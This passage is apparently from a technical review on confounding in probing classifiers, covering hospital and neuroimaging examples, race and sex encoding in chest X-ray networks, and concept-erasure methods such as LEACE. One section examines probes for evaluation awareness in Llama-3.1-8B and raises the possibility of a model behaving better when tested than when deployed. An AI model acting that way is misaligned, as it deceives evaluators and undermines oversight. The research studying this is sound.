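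They also compared the model's written reasoning with descriptions of the three kinds. The closest description was the intended one 42.5% of the time, which they interpret as the model reasoning in largely the same way throughout. But with 750 answers, 42.5% is about five standard errors above the 33.3% expected by chance, so the answers did differ somewhat, perhaps only in topic. A small test of whether the model uses the separation was inconclusive.

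The study therefore shows that the 100% score is not evidence of separate reasoning modes, but it can't show that the modes are absent. Statistical correction can't separate two variables that always coincide. Separating them requires different data, such as questions of several kinds from one benchmark, as Sahoo and colleagues recommend.

### Prompts that look like tests

Some researchers have used probes to look for evaluation awareness, a language model's ability to tell a test from real use. A model with this ability could behave better when tested than when deployed. The usual probe learns to separate benchmark questions from ordinary user requests, but the two also differ in layout.

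In experiments on Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, Devbunova (2026), *Is Evaluation Awareness Just Format Sensitivity?*, varied a prompt's purpose and layout separately. The two usual groups were questions from three benchmarks and requests people had sent to a chatbot. For a third group, another language model rewrote user requests as benchmark questions, for example with four answer options. The fourth group, meant to represent tests in a casual style, contained the first lines of dialogues from MuTual, a benchmark of reasoning about conversations.

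Devbunova first trained a probe on the two usual groups, benchmark questions and user requests, with 1,076 prompts in each. The median length was 248 characters for benchmark questions and 113 for user requests, so Devbunova selected requests whose spread of lengths matched that of the questions. Devbunova then trained a second probe on all four groups. The table gives the percentage of prompts that each layer-24 probe classified as tests.

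| Probe trained on | Benchmark questions | Dialogue lines | User requests | Rewritten user requests |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Two usual groups | 98.8 | 0.0 | 0.0 | 94.5 |
| All four groups | 98.5 | 100.0 | 0.0 | 7.2 |

The usual probe classified nearly all the rewritten requests as tests, although they came from real users. Some had accidentally included an answer, and removing the answers raised the share classified as tests from 55–70% to 94–95%. Rewriting requests in a formal, academic tone without changing their layout had almost no effect, so the probe was responding to layout rather than formality.

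Devbunova concludes that the second probe learned to recognise the purpose of a prompt once layout no longer revealed it. The evidence is weaker here, because purpose still coincides with source. All the real-use prompts, rewritten or not, began as requests from one collection, and all the casual test prompts came from MuTual. The MuTual prompts were opening lines of dialogues, which contain no obvious sign of a test and were shorter than the other prompts, so the probe could have scored 100% on them by recognising MuTual.

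Results on prompts from new sources support this doubt. Devbunova gave both probes 920 prompts from AdvBench and HarmBench, which test whether models comply with harmful requests, and neither probe classified any of them as a test. The second probe may have learned the purpose of its training prompts, but that did not carry over to these benchmarks.

### Two hospitals

Suppose hospitals A and B each contribute 500 scans to a study. Patients make up 80% of the people scanned at A and 20% at B. An encoder's representation contains nothing about the disease but reveals which scanner took the image. A probe will learn to answer "patient" for A and "healthy" for B:

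| | Patients | Healthy people | Correct answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hospital A | 400 | 100 | 400 |
| Hospital B | 100 | 400 | 400 |

The probe's accuracy and balanced accuracy are both 80%. Cross-validation on new people gives the same result, because they come from the same two hospitals. Within each hospital, the probe gives everybody the same answer, so its balanced accuracy is 50% and its AUC is 0.5. Plain accuracy would not reveal the failure, because it is still 80% within each hospital.

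The AUC over both hospitals is also 0.80, for a reason that appears when we count pairs. AUC compares every patient with every healthy person, which makes 250,000 pairs. In 64% of them the patient is from A and the healthy person from B, so the scanner gives the right answer. In 4% it's the other way round, and the scanner gives the wrong answer. Only the remaining 32% compare people from the same hospital. If a probe always ranks people from A above people from B, then

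$$\text{AUC}_{\text{overall}}=0.64+0.32\times\text{AUC}_{\text{within}}$$

A probe that could also detect the disease with an AUC of 0.70 within each hospital would score 0.86 overall. The overall score barely distinguishes a moderately useful representation from a useless one.

*Confounds in neuroimaging* (Weber, Teplin and colleagues, 2022) reports a real case of this kind. The researchers trained models on several types of brain scan from 970 young adults to predict grip strength, and tested them on 75 unrelated people. The models explained between 11% and 54% of the variance. But men usually have a stronger grip than women, so a model can predict grip strength partly by detecting sex from the scans. When the researchers corrected for sex, $R^2$ fell to between −0.04 and 0.08.

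### Predicting from the confounder alone

The easiest check is to predict the label from the suspected confounder alone, as the covariate-only baselines do for depression and externalizing. In the hospital example, the hospital's name predicts the disease with 80% accuracy, so the probe's 80% accuracy is no evidence that the scans show the disease.

In *How to control for confounds in decoding analyses of neuroimaging data*, Snoek, Miletić and Scholte (2018) predicted sex from the brain scans of 217 people. They wanted to know whether local brain structure differs between men and women, apart from men's larger average brain size. Brain size alone predicted sex with an F1 score of about 0.8.

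For text, the equivalent is a classifier that doesn't use the model's activations. Braun describes research in which Das and colleagues tried such a classifier on datasets for testing whether a language model was trained on a given text. It did well on several of them because the texts used in training and the other texts came from different periods and differed in topic and style.

This check only works for confounders that somebody has recorded. If the probe and the confounder predict the label equally well, that doesn't prove the probe relies on the confounder, and a probe that scores higher may be using another confounder that nobody thought of.

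### Matching, and testing within groups

Matching removes the link between the confounder and the covariate by discarding people from the dataset. In the hospital example, the researcher could keep 100 patients and 100 healthy people from each hospital, chosen at random. The hospital would then no longer predict whether someone is a patient, but the researcher would lose 600 of the 1,000 scans.

Matching is riskier when the confounder is continuous. Snoek and colleagues used an algorithm to select a subset of people in whom brain size and sex were nearly uncorrelated, which excluded 46% of the participants in one analysis and 40% in another. They expected the scores to fall because brain size could no longer help predict sex, but in many of their analyses the scores rose.

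Snoek and colleagues traced the rise in accuracy to the matching algorithm, which had made the test easier by discarding people who were harder to classify from their scans than those it kept. They also simulated 1,000 datasets and examined the one where matching raised accuracy most, from 59% to 80%. In that dataset, the classifier was wrong on 75% of the discarded cases and 20% of the retained ones. Choosing people at random within each hospital and diagnosis avoids this bias, because the people who remain are typical of their group.

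Testing within groups wastes less data than matching. The researcher calculates the AUC separately in each hospital and averages the results. If the scanner adds the same amount to every score from a hospital, the ranking within that hospital doesn't change. For a useless probe, the standard error of this average is about 0.023 with all 1,000 people, compared with 0.029 after matching. The method becomes impractical when there are many hospitals with a few patients each, or several confounders.

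*How to remove or control confounds in predictive models* (Chyzhyk, Varoquaux and colleagues, 2022) extends the idea to continuous confounders such as age. The method selects a test set in which the covariate and the confounder are independent. It starts with the whole dataset as the test set and repeatedly moves four people to the training set, so no data are lost. It is more likely to move people whose combination of values is more common than independence would predict, such as old patients in a study where most patients are old.

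The probe still learns from confounded data. If it relies on age, it will score poorly on the selected test set, even if a probe trained on balanced data could have detected the disease. The method also fails when the covariate and the confounder are very strongly related, because the algorithm then selects nearly the same people for every test set. Chyzhyk and colleagues recommend measuring how much the test sets overlap.

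### Testing at a new site

A probe can't use the difference between two scanners if all its training data come from one of them. Leave-one-site-out testing applies this by training the probe on all hospitals but one and testing it on the one left out. Devbunova's rewritten requests were a similar test for text, since their format had never appeared with that label in the usual probe's training data.

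Zheng, Ravid and colleagues (2024), in *Denoising VAE as an Explainable Feature Reduction and Diagnostic Pipeline for Autism*, used both a random split and leave-one-site-out testing. They adjusted each person's fMRI correlations for site, age and gender, then compressed them from 34,980 numbers to ten with a variational autoencoder. A support vector machine then detected autism with 67% accuracy in a randomly chosen fifth of about 1,000 people. The data came from 35 sites, but only four had more than 20 people in each group. When they left out each of these four sites in turn for testing, the average AUC was 0.63.

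A drop in score at a new site is ambiguous, because the patients or the scanner may differ in ways that would lower the score of even a probe that had learned to detect the disease. A good score at a new site also doesn't rule out a confounder that is present everywhere. Chyzhyk and colleagues note that patients tend to move more than healthy people during a scan, and this may be true at every hospital.

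### Regressing the confounder out

Regression keeps all the people and changes the representation instead. For each number $j$ in the representation, the researcher fits a line that predicts it from the confounder $c$, and keeps what the line can't predict:

$$x^{\text{clean}}_{ij}=x_{ij}-\hat a_j-\hat b_j c_i$$

With two hospitals, this subtracts each hospital's average vector from its scans.

Subtracting the hospital averages also removes part of the disease's effect, because the disease shifts the average more at the hospital with more patients. If the disease raises one of the numbers by $d$, the subtraction leaves a difference of only $0.64d$ between all patients and all healthy people. In general, the remaining share is $1-r^2$, where $r$ is the correlation between hospital and diagnosis, here 0.6. At a correlation of 1 nothing remains, which is why Sahoo and colleagues' last check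 had to give a score near chance.

The researcher should estimate the line from only the training people in each fold, then apply it to the test people. When Snoek and colleagues estimated it from the whole dataset before splitting, all their predictions from white-matter scans were less accurate than chance. In simulated data with no real signal, accuracy was 0% when there were 1,000 features and the confounder matched the label perfectly.

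Regressing a confounder out of the whole dataset can push a probe's score below chance. In the extreme case, the confounder is the label itself, so after regression the patients' values for each feature average exactly zero. If the patients in the nine training folds average slightly above zero by chance, those in the test fold must average below zero, by nine times as much. The probe therefore learns to associate slightly high values with patients, but the patients in the test fold have low ones. Over many features these reversals add up, and the probe misclassifies almost everyone.

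Estimating the line inside each fold removed the problem, and scores in the simulations returned to chance. In the real scans, scores were lower than without correction but still clearly above chance, so the scans contained information about sex beyond what a linear correction for brain size removes. Snoek and colleagues conclude that, of the methods they tested, only regression within folds controls properly for confounders.

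### How removal can add information

Hamdan, Love and colleagues (2023) found in *Confound-leakage* that removing confounds by regression can go wrong when the probe is nonlinear, even if the regression is done within folds. They used 6,016 speech measurements to distinguish people with ADHD from others in a sample of 126. A random forest, which combines many decision trees, had an AUC of 0.71. The AUC rose to 0.86 after they regressed out age, sex, education and a depression score, and to 0.91 when they regressed out only the depression score.

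The increase must have come from the step that removed the depression score, not from uncovering signs of ADHD that depression had been hiding. Hamdan and colleagues tested this by shuffling each speech measurement among the participants, which destroyed any relation to ADHD, and then removing the depression score as before. The AUC was still 0.84. The removal step had added traces of the depression score to the measurements, and the forest could use them to predict ADHD because the score and ADHD had a correlation of 0.61.

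This can happen with a feature that is always 0 or 1. Say its average is 0.30 in hospital A and 0.32 in hospital B. After hospital is regressed out, people from A have the values −0.30 or 0.70, and people from B have −0.32 or 0.68. The averages are now equal, but the exact value still identifies each person's hospital. A decision tree can separate −0.30 from −0.32, whereas a weighted sum can make little use of so small a difference. In data on heart disease, Hamdan and colleagues regressed the diagnosis itself out of two such features, and a tree's AUC for predicting the diagnosis rose from 0.74 to 0.99.

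Continuous features can also leak if their distributions are skewed or have several peaks, because regression aligns the averages but not the shapes. This apparently caused the leak in the speech measurements, which were continuous. Sparse autoencoder latents may be especially vulnerable because most of them are exactly zero, and subtracting a different average in each group turns those zeros into a value that identifies the group.

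Hamdan and colleagues also used the label itself as the strongest possible confounder and removed it from ten public datasets. Random forests and neural networks each improved on seven of the ten, and single decision trees on eight. Logistic regression did worse after removal, as it should, and they found no leak in any linear model. With simulated confounders correlated with the label at 0.2 to 0.8, they found signs of a leak in five of the ten datasets. *Pitfalls in using ML to predict cognitive function performance* reports a slight improvement after removing sex, age and education, and attributes it to the same cause.

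Anyone who combines regression with a nonlinear probe should therefore repeat the analysis with shuffled features. A score above chance indicates a leak, but the test can miss leaks that depend on the original relation between the feature and the confounder. In one of Hamdan and colleagues' simulations, removing the confounder raised $R^2$ from 0.29 to 0.42 without any real effect, and the test with shuffled features didn't detect the leak, so a linear probe is safer after regression.

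Another way to check a correction for confounding is to test whether the confounder is still linked to the inputs and to the label. *Structural differences in adolescent brains can predict alcohol misuse* compares regression with two ways of balancing the data, treating sex and recruitment site as confounders. For each method, it also tests how well the scans predict sex and site, and how well sex and site predict alcohol misuse. The scans should no longer predict sex or site after successful regression, and sex and site should no longer predict alcohol misuse after successful balancing.

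### When adjustment is wrong

Whether a variable is a confounder depends on the research question. Snoek and colleagues give the example of schizophrenia and substance abuse, which often occur together and both affect the brain. A researcher studying schizophrenia would want to remove the effect of substance abuse, while one studying substance abuse would want to remove the effect of schizophrenia.

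Adjusting for a variable is a mistake when that variable is part of the effect of interest. Alzheimer's disease shrinks the brain, so removing brain volume from a representation would remove some of the best evidence of the disease. A low score after this adjustment would not mean that the original representation lacked information about the disease.

Weber and colleagues' study of grip strength is harder to judge. The researchers also predicted sex from the scans, with accuracies between 68% and 93%, which fell to between 57% and 69% when they removed grip strength from the scans. Correcting for either variable removes much of the score for the other, so the corrections alone can't show whether the models had detected sex, strength or something related to both. If part of the difference in strength between men and women arises in the brain, correcting for sex removes that part too.

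A researcher who only wants accurate predictions may not need to adjust for the confounder, provided that it has the same relation to the covariate wherever the probe is used. In the two hospitals, knowing where a person was scanned improves the prediction.

Adjusting for a collider, a variable that both the covariate and the input influence, can also create a relation that didn't exist. Suppose dementia and old head injuries are unrelated in the population, but both lead people to visit a memory clinic. Among the clinic's visitors, those without dementia are more likely to have an injury, since something else must have brought them there. A probe tested only on these visitors could then predict dementia from the absence of an injury, but this would fail in the general population.

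## Race and sex in chest X-ray networks: decodable information and used information

Even if a probe's score passes every check for confounding, it shows only that the probe can read the information, not that the network uses it. The difference matters most when the information is a patient's race. Since 2022, researchers have debated whether networks that detect disease in chest X-rays also rely on race, which radiologists generally can't tell from the images.

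### Recognising race in an X-ray

In *AI recognition of patient race in medical imaging*, Gichoya, Banerjee and colleagues (2022) trained networks to predict whether patients had described themselves as Asian, Black or White. They used three collections of chest X-rays, each with more than 220,000 images. The AUC for each group was between 0.97 and 0.99 on held-out images from the collection used for training, and between 0.91 and 0.98 on the other collections.

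The signal survived heavy damage to the images. The AUC stayed above 0.95 when the researchers shrank the images to 160 × 160 pixels, and it was still better than chance at 4 × 4. Adding noise lowered it to 0.74–0.80, and blurring lowered it to 0.64–0.72. Some networks still did well on images filtered so strongly that the radiologists on the team could not tell they were X-rays. In most cases, performance was almost as good with a ninth of the image as with the whole image.

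Gichoya and colleagues also tried to predict race from possible confounders. Body-mass index gave an AUC of 0.55, the patients' diagnoses at most 0.61, and a combination of age, sex, disease and body build 0.65. Differences between scanners are unlikely to explain the networks' performance, because networks trained on images from a single hospital or machine also did well. However, a network trained on data with an equal distribution of diseases had an AUC of only 0.75, a result that Gichoya and colleagues list but do not discuss. Equalising the diseases may have left too little training data, or disease may matter more than the other checks suggest.

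Race is harder to predict from some kinds of image than others. In *Confounders mediate AI prediction of demographics in medical imaging*, a study of heart ultrasound videos, networks predicted age and sex accurately, including at other hospitals. Their predictions of race were less accurate, generalised poorly and seemed to rely on confounders.

Gichoya and colleagues conclude that medical networks appear to use their ability to recognise race in ways that lead to different health outcomes, but their experiments don't test this. Training a network to predict race can show that an image contains information about race. A network trained to detect disease might not use that information.

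### Probing a disease network

Glocker, Jones and colleagues (2023), in *Algorithmic encoding of protected characteristics in chest X-ray disease detection models*, studied networks trained to detect 14 conditions. They froze each network and replaced its last layer with one trained to predict race. This is a linear probe on the 1,024 numbers that the original last layer used to detect disease. They ran the same probe on networks that could not have learned about race from X-rays and on networks trained on X-rays from only one racial group. The table gives the AUCs on CheXpert, a public collection of X-rays.

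| Frozen network | White | Asian | Black |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trained on disease, all patients | 0.78 | 0.80 | 0.78 |
| Trained on disease, White patients only | 0.77 | 0.79 | 0.79 |
| Trained on ordinary photographs | 0.77 | 0.79 | 0.78 |
| Random weights | 0.70 | 0.75 | 0.67 |

Features from a network trained on photographs, with no X-rays, predicted race about as well as features from a network trained to detect disease in chest X-rays. For sex, the AUC was above 0.90 for the photograph network, the disease network trained on all patients, and a disease network trained only on men.

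A probe can therefore score highly on race even if the disease network doesn't use race in its predictions. Glocker and colleagues illustrate this with coloured shapes described by two features. One weighted sum of the features separates the colours, and a different weighted sum separates the shapes. A probe on a colour classifier's features would identify every shape, although shape has no effect on how the classifier labels colour.

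They also trained a network on disease, sex and race together. Its average AUC for race was about 0.17 higher than that of the probes on the disease network, but it was no better at detecting disease. The disease network had evidently lost some of the information about race in the images. The lack of improvement on disease is weaker evidence that the disease network did not use race, because a network that already used race would not need the extra labels.

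### Equalising the patients

A network could treat racial groups differently without using race, because the groups differ in age and health. Glocker and colleagues set one threshold for all patients so that the network wrongly labelled 20% of those with a finding as "no finding", an error that could lead to missed treatment. For Black patients, the error rate was 23% in CheXpert and 25% in MIMIC-CXR, another public collection.

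Black patients in CheXpert were on average five to eight years younger than the others. Glocker and colleagues resampled the test scans so that the racial groups had equal numbers, similar ages and the same prevalence of disease. The error rates for Black patients fell to 20% and 21%, so most of the gap had come from the composition of the test data.

The gap remained for pleural effusion (fluid around the lungs). In the resampled CheXpert data, the network detected 72% of cases in Black patients and 78% in White patients. It also raised fewer false alarms for Black patients, but not enough to offset the lower detection rate. One possible cause is that the network used race. Another is mistakes in the labels, which resampling can't correct. For example, doctors may have misdiagnosed one group more often.

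Glocker and colleagues looked for signs that the disease network used race or sex by plotting the main directions of variation (principal components) in its representation. The first component separated sick from healthy patients. Men and women did not differ significantly along it, and of the three pairs of racial groups, only Asian and Black patients differed significantly ($p=0.019$). In the network trained on all three tasks, sex dominated the first component, disease was clearest in the second, and race appeared mainly in the third and fourth.

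Glocker and colleagues interpret this as a sign that the network encodes disease, sex and race largely separately, but the evidence is indirect, because the last layer can give a large weight to a direction that varies little. The network's outputs are more informative. Its score for pleural effusion differed significantly between Black patients and each of the other groups. They found no strong evidence that the network used race, but could not rule it out.

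### A foundation model with larger gaps

Later that year, *Risk of Bias in Chest Radiography Deep Learning Foundation Models* (2023), by the same four researchers, examined an encoder intended for many tasks. It was trained on more than 800,000 chest X-rays, mostly from India. Users could send it images and receive representations, but could not change its weights.

The researchers compared men with women, and each pair of racial groups, along the first three principal components. Ten of the 12 comparisons showed a significant difference, versus four of 12 for the earlier disease network.

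They then trained classifiers on the frozen representation and measured performance as the share of cases detected minus the share of false alarms. For "no finding", performance was 6.8–7.8% lower for women than the average over all groups. For pleural effusion, it was 10.7–11.6% lower for Black patients. The classifiers also did worse overall than the disease network.

The larger gaps are a good reason not to use this encoder without further testing, but they don't show that race information caused the errors. The disease network was trained end to end on CheXpert images, while the foundation model stayed frozen, so poor adaptation to the dataset could have contributed to both the foundation model's lower performance and its larger gaps. *Detecting shortcut learning for fair medical AI using shortcut testing* proposes measuring whether the strength of encoding correlates with unequal performance,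 which requires more than two networks.

### Properties the task doesn't need

In *Probing the Probing Paradigm*, Ravichander, Belinkov and Hovy (2020) tested directly whether a network keeps information that is useless for its task. Their networks took two sentences and classified the second as following from the first, contradicting it or doing neither.

To make verb tense useless, they kept only the 69,652 training pairs in which both main verbs were in the past tense. They did the same for singular subjects and singular objects. For comparison, they trained the same networks on equally large samples of ordinary pairs. The probe was a small neural network, trained and tested on sentences with different key words. The table shows its percentage accuracy on one of the architectures, where guessing would score 50%.

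| Property | Pretrained word vectors: property varied | Pretrained word vectors: property constant | Random word vectors: property varied | Random word vectors: property constant |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tense | 82.9 | 82.8 | 63.8 | 63.1 |
| Number of the subject | 79.5 | 78.8 | 68.5 | 69.1 |
| Number of the object | 76.1 | 75.5 | 63.9 | 63.8 |

Making a property useless for the task hardly changed the probe's scores. Much of the information came from the word vectors the networks started with, since accuracy fell sharply when training started from random ones. Even then, the probe did better than chance on properties that could not have helped with the task.

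If every training sentence is in the past tense, the network has no reason to represent tense, but it also has no opportunity to learn to ignore it. Ravichander and colleagues' second experiment avoids this problem by varying an irrelevant property during training. They used strings of the letters *a* and *b*, and the task was to decide whether two strings began with the same letter. They inserted a *c* into a random half of the strings. The *c* had no bearing on the answer, yet a probe could detect it well above chance. Smaller networks retained less of this information.

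### Removing a direction

The simplest causal test of use removes the direction that a linear probe relies on. If the probe's weights are $w$, null-space projection replaces each vector $x$ with

$$x'=Px,\qquad P=I-\frac{ww^\top}{\lVert w\rVert^2}$$

where $I$ is the identity matrix. The probe's weighted sum $w^\top x'$ is then zero for everybody.

Suppose a representation has two numbers. The first averages 1 for men and −1 for women, and the second averages 0 for both. Within each sex, the numbers are normally distributed with variances of 2 and 1 and a covariance of −1. The best linear probe for sex has weights $w=(1,1)$ and an AUC of 0.92. For a person with the vector $(3,1)$, the weighted sum is 4 and $\lVert w\rVert^2$ is 2, so

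$$x'=(3,1)-\tfrac42(1,1)=(1,-1)$$

If the network's disease score is the first number, removing the direction lowers the score from 3 to 1, so the score depended on that direction. If the score is the first number minus the second, it is 2 before and after the removal, so it did not depend on that direction.

One projection usually isn't enough to stop linear probes from predicting sex. In the example, the first number minus the second still averages 1 for men and −1 for women after the projection, so a new probe can predict sex with an AUC of 0.74. In *Null It Out*, Ravfogel and colleagues (2020) train a new probe after each projection and remove its direction, repeating this until no linear probe does better than guessing. Because the vectors in the example have only two numbers, a second projection would reduce them all to zero.

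Elazar, Ravfogel and colleagues (2020), in *Amnesic Probing*, used this procedure on BERT, a language model whose vectors have 768 numbers. They removed a grammatical property from the vectors and passed the result to the layer that predicts words. To check that the loss of accuracy didn't come merely from deleting so many directions, they separately removed the same number of random directions. Before any removal, BERT predicted words with 94% accuracy. The table gives accuracies as percentages.

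| Property | Probe accuracy | Directions removed | Word accuracy without the property | Word accuracy without random directions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grammatical relation | 76.0 | 738 | 7.1 | 12.3 |
| Part of speech, 45 classes | 89.5 | 585 | 12.3 | 56.5 |
| Part of speech, 12 classes | 92.3 | 264 | 61.9 | 89.7 |
| Type of name | 93.5 | 133 | 83.1 | 92.6 |
| Start of a phrase | 85.1 | 36 | 94.2 | 93.8 |
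| End of a phrase | 83.1 | 22 | 94.3 | 93.9 |

A probe could detect where phrases started and ended with well over 80% accuracy, but removing that information did not harm the model's performance. Removing part-of-speech information did far more damage than removing random directions. Across the six properties, probe accuracy had almost no correlation with the damage caused by removing the property.

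Elazar and colleagues have only weak evidence for their further conclusion that BERT uses grammatical relations. Removing 738 of a vector's 768 directions leaves little of it, and removing random directions was nearly as harmful. When the words BERT had to predict were hidden from it, both kinds of removal reduced its accuracy to 4.67%.

### What else the removal deletes

In *Probing Classifiers are Unreliable for Concept Removal and Detection*, Kumar and colleagues (2022) found that a probe gave weight to features other than the property it was trained to predict, even in a setting designed to favour the probe. Removing the probe's direction can therefore delete those features or leave part of the property in place.

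Both errors occur in the two-number example. The second number by itself contains no information about sex, but the probe uses it to cancel noise in the first. A disease score equal to the second number would change from 1 to −1 after the first projection, and a researcher would wrongly conclude that the score depended on sex. A score equal to the first number minus the second differs between men and women, but the projection leaves it unchanged.

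Elazar and colleagues had partly anticipated the problem. After removing a property, they gave the model back its correct value and retrained the word-prediction layer. Accuracy recovered for most properties, but only to 74% for grammatical relations, so the removal had also deleted something else. Recovery doesn't prove that a removal was precise, because retraining may let the model compensate for other losses.

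*Better Hit the Nail on the Head than Beat around the Bush* (2022) uses a better direction, the difference between the group averages, and removes it in a single projection. In the example, this sets the first number to zero and leaves the second unchanged. In tests on gender in word vectors, it blocked linear probes about as well as 35 rounds of null-space projection and changed the similarities between other words less.

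Belrose and colleagues (2023), in *LEACE*, derived a formula for the smallest average squared change that defeats every linear probe. For a two-way attribute, it can be written as

$$x'=x-\frac{w^\top(x-\mu)}{w^\top c}\,c$$

where $\mu$ is the overall average, $c$ is the difference between the group averages, and $w$ holds the weights of the least-squares probe. The method measures each vector with the probe but subtracts along the difference between the averages. In the example, $c=(2,0)$ and the person's vector becomes

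$$x'=(3,1)-\tfrac42(2,0)=(-1,1)$$

The second number is intact, and men and women now have the same average. The mean squared change is 2, compared with 3 for setting the first number to zero.

A better formula can't help when the property and the task really are related. Haijun He, Li and colleagues (2026) show this in *Erasing the Wrong Thing* with 19,237 chest X-rays. The task was to detect pneumothorax, or air around the lung, and the attribute to erase was the presence of a chest tube, which doctors use to treat pneumothorax. Pneumothorax appeared in 88% of the images with a tube and 11% of those without.

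LEACE forces every weighted sum of the representation's features to have the same average with and without a tube. Suppose a disease score is $d$ points higher when a pneumothorax is present. Because 88% of people with tubes have a pneumothorax, compared with 11% of people without, the average score of people with tubes should be $(0.88-0.11)\,d=0.77d$ higher. To remove this difference, LEACE has to lower their scores by the same amount, which makes their disease harder to detect.

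After LEACE erased tube information, the linear probe's AUC for pneumothorax fell from 0.907 to 0.731. Much of this drop comes from forcing images with and without tubes to have the same average representation, so it doesn't show that the probe relied heavily on tubes. There were signs that it relied on them to some extent. Erasing tube information separately among people with and without pneumothorax left the AUC at 0.865, and hid the tube from someone who already knew the diagnosis about as well as the first erasure did.

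### Removing race from chest X-ray representations

Kim, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *Encoding Versus Linear Use of Patient Characteristics in Chest X-Ray Foundation Models*, used attribute removal to address the question Glocker and colleagues had left open. They took frozen representations of 230,697 X-rays from six encoders, regressed out one patient attribute at a time, and retrained a linear classifier for each of ten findings.

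Sex was the easiest attribute to predict, with an AUC of 0.942, but removing it lowered the AUC for the findings by less than 0.001 on average. The AUC for predicting race was 0.83, and removing race lowered the findings AUC by 0.0015. Heart failure was harder to predict, with an AUC of 0.774, but removing it reduced the findings AUC by 0.018, the largest drop for any attribute.

The results for sex and race are good evidence that linear classifiers on these representations don't need either. They don't show whether an existing classifier uses race, because Kim and colleagues retrained the classifier after each removal, and the retrained classifier could have relied on other information. The figure for heart failure is also ambiguous. Removal reduced performance most for attributes strongly associated with a finding, and removing such an attribute deletes some of the evidence for the finding.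 Kim and colleagues therefore call their measure associational, not causal.

Removing information about race didn't make performance more equal either. The average gap in AUC between the best- and worst-scoring racial groups was 0.071 before removal and 0.070 after. Also removing information about heart failure and atrial fibrillation (an irregular heartbeat) raised the gap to 0.079. Unequal performance is therefore poor evidence that a classifier uses race. Some of the gap may be due to chance, since estimates for the smaller groups are noisy and the highest and lowest of four estimates will differ even if the true values are equal.

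### When the probe fails

The opposite mistake is to conclude from a failed probe that the information is absent. Elazar and colleagues make this mistake when they write that a network can't use a property if a probe for it does no better than guessing. The representations studied by Kim and colleagues are a counterexample. After Kim and colleagues regressed out sex and race, a small neural network could still predict sex with an AUC of 0.97 and race with an AUC of 0.91. So they repeated the removal for five attributes with a nonlinear method. Of the five, sex and race still mattered least, but removing them now had a small effect.

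Haijun He and colleagues found the same with photographs of faces. After they applied LEACE, linear probes for attributes such as high cheekbones had an AUC of exactly 0.5 on the images used to fit the eraser, as the method guarantees. On new images, linear probes reached about 0.55 and small neural networks reached 0.86 to 0.90.

A linear probe's failure is more informative when only a linear layer follows the layer it tests. The last layer of Glocker and colleagues' disease network computes weighted sums, so it can make little use of information that no weighted sum can extract. Information that a linear probe misses in an earlier layer could still affect the diagnosis, because later layers can combine that layer's outputs in nonlinear ways.
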